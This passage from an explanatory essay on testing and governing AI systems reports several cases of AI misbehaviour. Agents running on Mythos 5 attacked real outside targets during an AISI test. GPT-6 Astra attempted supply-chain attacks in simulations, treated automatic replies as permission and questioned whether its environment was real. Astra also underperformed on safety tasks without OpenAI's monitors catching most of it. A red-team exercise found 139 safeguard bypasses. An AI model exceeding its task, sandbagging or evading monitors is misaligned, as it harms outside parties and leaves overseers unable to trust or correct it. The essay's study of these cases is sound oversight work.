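AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty setup led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, but agents also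 acted outside the task when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions, but that figure isn't a forecast of how often customers will see them. The public product has safeguards that AISI had removed, and the runs weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Although the agents were using the real internet, AISI couldn't establish when they understood that their targets were real and when they thought the targets were part of an exercise.

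Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day. AISI has since decided to justify internet access case by case, watch tests as they run, and check that each challenge has a legitimate solution.

### A fully simulated test

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would behave similarly, this time in a simulation where nothing the agent did could reach the outside world. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how another model played every computer, website and person the agent dealt with. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a hard security challenge had failed and the internet seemed open, and ran each five times. They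 again switched off the cyber classifiers to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains.

Astra reached the most serious stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, in 0%. Some runs ended before the agent could get that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

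In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs that reached the most serious stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Anyone who uses an agent can easily take this precaution, though 8% would still be far too high for a real system.

Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs of these ten scenarios. The only reply was an automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The same could happen at a business that uses software to answer its agent's questions overnight.

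The main doubt is whether Astra acted this way because it had detected the simulation. Its reasoning often included doubts about whether its surroundings were real, and it found some genuine mistakes in the simulation, which it sometimes gave as its justification. It seems to have done this more than the older models, which may explain part of the increase from 6% to 29%. But Astra also cited mistakes that didn't exist, such as when it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues add that Astra broke the rules of its task whether or not the targets were real, and so failed to follow instructions.

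Customers can't use the 29% figure to estimate how often the released product will behave like this. AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and expects that the classifiers missing from the test would have blocked much of it. OpenAI also monitors every session in which the released Astra uses tools. The test can show that the model will attempt such an attack under some conditions, which is a good reason not to rely on its training alone. To find out whether the classifiers and monitoring would stop it, testers would have to rerun the scenarios with both switched on.

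OpenAI's own results for Astra look more reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse when a task seems impossible and the internet seems accessible. Neither an average over ordinary work nor a test made up only of provocations would reveal both patterns.

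To test the refund assistant, the shop can use a copy of its order database filled with invented customers, a stand-in for the payment service, and an email system that delivers only to testers. The shop should make the invented orders as untidy as real ones, and have the software block messages to outsiders instead of just telling the assistant not to send them.

### Checking the forecast

In a *staged release*, a company gives a system to a small group first and lets more people use it only if the results match the forecast. OpenAI did this internally with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

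Suppose the shop opens the refund assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. At its forecast error rate of 0.5%, it would expect five wrong replies. If the forecast is exactly right, there will still be eight or more about 13% of the time by chance, so eight is no reason to abandon the forecast. Twelve or more would occur about 0.5% of the time. If the shop counts twelve, it should find out what differs from the test before letting in more customers.

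The comparison is fair only if the shop grades the conversations by the same rule as before. It should also choose the first customers at random, because volunteers may be more patient than other customers. A small first stage may still attract few fraudsters, who have little reason to study an assistant that most customers can't yet use.

The shop needs to keep measuring after the full release. If an employee grades 200 random conversations a week, the forecast is one wrong reply a week. Double the rate would produce two, which could easily be bad luck. Over ten weeks, the expected totals are 10 at the forecast rate and 20 at double that rate. If the shop investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it has about an 84% chance of catching the doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. By then, at 200,000 conversations a year, a doubled rate will have produced about 190 more wrong replies than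 forecast. The shop should also watch complaints and reversed refunds, which may reveal a problem sooner.

Automated monitors can check every conversation, but they miss problems. Two months after Astra's release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had missed most of it. A clean result from a monitor is therefore weaker evidence than a random sample that people have graded.

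An AI system needs a new test after an update, and the overall score may not show what has changed. Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant each fail 20 of the shop's 500 test messages. The update may have fixed 12 old failures and introduced 12 new ones, including the widow's request. The shop should compare the two versions message by message and add some recent messages that neither version has been tested on.

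Tests can change after release, as products do. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because of a faulty setup, and reran it on revised versions of some alignment tests. When a test changes, testers need to run the old model on the new version, or they can't tell whether a better score comes from the model or the test. When AISI tested the updated GPT-6.2 Astra on a new simulated network, it ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same network. The safeguards were off for all three, and AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

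If its contract allows, the shop should lock the version of the model it rents, so the supplier can't change it without warning, and keep the previous version ready. Switching back would stop new mistakes within minutes, but it wouldn't recover refunds the assistant had already paid to the wrong people.

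## Who must run these tests, and who is allowed to?

So far, the shop has tested its refund assistant because a bad one would lose it money and customers. For some other AI systems, governments also influence testing. European law requires certain developers to test what they build. The United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements with the largest companies, and Britain's government testers depend on those companies to provide their models.

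### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most testing duties on *providers*, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. *Deployers*, the organisations that use a system in their work, have fewer duties. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and affects that product's safety, or if organisations use it in a listed field such as education, employment or criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The refund assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk, but a system that ranked the shop's job applicants would be.

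Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for risks throughout the system's life, both from its intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This stops the provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, but the Act doesn't set the pass mark itself. The provider of a hiring system could accept a failure rate of 1% or 0.1%, as long as it can defend that choice as suitable for hiring.

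In most of the listed fields, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Outside checks are mandatory mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (the Act's term for red teaming), and reduce the serious risks it finds. Article 55 doesn't require an outsider to do any of this. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. A company that follows it must use independent evaluators in most cases, but can go ahead without them if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

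The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The amendment postponed only certain duties, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. SAIG, which publishes a timeline of the Act's deadlines, says the duties on general-purpose models were not postponed. Article 55 has therefore applied since August 2025. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

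### Does Article 14 require oversight to work?

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

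A provider could plausibly meet the awareness duty with a warning in the manual and a page of training material. Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer must catch or require anyone to measure it. A lawyer could argue that the word "effectively" implies a need for evidence, and that the tests under Article 9 should therefore cover the overseer as well as the system. That reading seems more sensible to me, but courts are unlikely to settle the question before the duties apply.

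Awareness alone may also do little. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and they still missed most of the silent errors. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which was common in several of the experiments on overseers. A provider could satisfy the article by making overseers more suspicious of everything, which would harm the applicants or patients whose correct results they then reject.

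Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act gives the awareness duty to the system's maker, when the deployer should hold it or at least share it. The bias appears in the deployer's workplace. The maker of a hiring system can write a good warning, but the employer decides whether a recruiter must review 50 applications a day or 500.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that a recruiter wrongly followed the AI, a regulator has to know what the right decision was, and in hiring there may be no agreed answer. Seeded errors partly solve this, because the tester knows what is wrong with each one. For example, a tester could swap two applicants' exam results and see whether the recruiter notices. Seeding works for errors of fact, but much less well for errors of judgement.

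In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how companies should carry out the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. European standards bodies are still writing them, and a company that follows the published standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching duties (Data Protection Report, 2026). Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to draw on current research about automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. If the standards require only training records, a company could comply without learning how many errors its overseers catch.

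### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
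- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

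The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

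Little is known about the tests themselves. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The published accounts don't specify any tests, a pass mark, the access an auditor will get, what happens to a release if the auditor finds a serious fault, or whether anyone must publish the findings.

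An auditor might assess whether controls are working without testing a model. She could confirm that a company has a monitoring system, that staff read its alerts and that managers respond to them, but never try to get a dangerous action past it. This would resemble the checklist that Langer and colleagues compare with an experiment. The deadlines add to the doubt, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that an auditor would check.

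The US government also tests models itself. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An order in June set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

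### Britain's access to new models

AISI, the British government's testing institute, describes its role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". It can do that only if companies share models before release, which is voluntary. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Mythos in April 2026, but not Mythos 5.1 in September. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its tests before a release.

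Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had no access. A month earlier, AISI had published a report on agents that attacked real people and organisations during a test. Most of those agents ran on Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't explain the exclusion or link it to the report, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

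An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior US official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they’re American companies". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Bloomberg confirmed the report with a British official. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

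Politico published its report two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names these as the models affected. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) also reported this, without an immediate comment from either company or the White House. AISI has since published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

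The dispute lasted about a month. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before the news about Mythos 5.1, but neither AISI nor the British government had any legal means of getting later models. Access depended on the companies' willingness, which depended partly on a foreign government.

### What each kind of tester can do

| Tester | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
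| Developer | The model, its training records and users' conversations | None | Chooses what to publish | Full |
| Hired auditor | What the contract allows | Depends on the client for income | Often needs the client's consent to publish | Usually none |
| Government | In the US and UK, mostly what companies agree to share | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Can withhold results | Varies by country |
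| Public | The released product | High | Free to publish, at some legal risk | None, since testing starts after release |

Developers have the best access and the power to delay a release, but they also lose the most money by delaying. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal findings are of little use if the people who decide on the release can ignore them. The accord's board committee might help if its members are willing to delay a product.

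A hired auditor can bring skills that the developer lacks, as Trajectory Labs did for Fable 5.1. But an auditor who reports too many faults may not get the next contract. A shared fund that pays auditors, or a regulator that assigns them, would weaken the incentive to underreport faults.

Government testers don't need the developer's business, and their findings can change a product before release, as AISI's did with GPT-5.6. Governments may also have more power over releases than their testing schemes give them. The June order gave the US government no right to block a model, but that same month the government used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the EU, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict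 or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine a provider that refuses, but it doesn't approve models before release.

Members of the public can test what they like and publish what they find. But they can't prevent the first harm, and they rarely see the safeguards or logs that would explain a failure. The legal protection for good-faith testers that Majumdar and colleagues propose would help most here.

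### A government test that nobody published

Government testers who are independent of companies can still keep their findings from the public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as part of ARIA, which also tested the meal planner and the television guide. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a program that generates video avatars, and a product meant to protect other AI systems.

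The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also found that some risk categories in NIST's own framework were too vague to use, and knowing this would have helped others applying the framework.

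NIST never published the report. Several people familiar with it told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so this explanation comes only from people who weren't speaking for the agency.

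Representatives of the companies attended, so they may have learned about the faults in their own products. Developers of similar models, and businesses choosing between them, did not get the report. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the 139 methods were serious, how many attempts they took, or whether anyone repaired the faults. NIST did publish detailed scores from the ARIA pilot, where the worst outcomes were spoilers and bad recipes.

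### Should outside testing be mandatory?

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued during the September dispute that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said, however, that withholding one model might be a one-off decision, and that the next launch would show whether it was a policy. That launch came within weeks, and the White House request applied to it.

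A legal duty would stop companies from opting out of outside tests or picking only the testers they like. It could also require them to give every tester the same access, which would make results easier to compare, and require someone to publish at least a summary. But a British law wouldn't have fully resolved the September dispute. If Britain had required the companies to submit their models for testing and the US had forbidden them to share the models, they could have obeyed both only by not releasing the models in Britain. Mandatory testing of models sold worldwide therefore needs some agreement between governments about who tests first and who accepts whose results.

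Opponents of required testing object to its cost. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reported, though he was writing about regulation in general. The cost of testing varies widely. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of red teaming would cost a frontier developer very little relative to its budget. A trial with over a thousand participants, like the one in Oxford, costs far more, and a small company might not be able to afford it. Cost is a good reason to limit the duty to the most capable models and the riskiest uses, as the EU does, but it does little to justify exempting the largest developers.

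Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 less than a month apart, so a 30-day review of the first could still have been running when the second was ready. Waiting can also do harm because people keep using older models, which did worse in Transluce's tests with users in crisis. A law could reduce the delay by letting testers start on early versions and requiring only a short retest for small updates, but testers would then have to check that the final version hadn't changed in any important way.

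The security objection is that a model skilled at finding software flaws is dangerous in anyone's hands, including a tester's. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives this as the American reason for testing first. AISI's own incident in July shows that the worry is plausible. Testers can work remotely while the model's weights stay with the developer, but that wouldn't have prevented the July incident. A law that gives testers a right to access dangerous models should therefore also set rules for the testers, such as requiring that tests be monitored as they run.

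Security can justify keeping an attack secret until developers have fixed the flaw, but it is a much weaker reason for never disclosing who tested a model, what kinds of failure they looked for, or whether the company fixed what they found.
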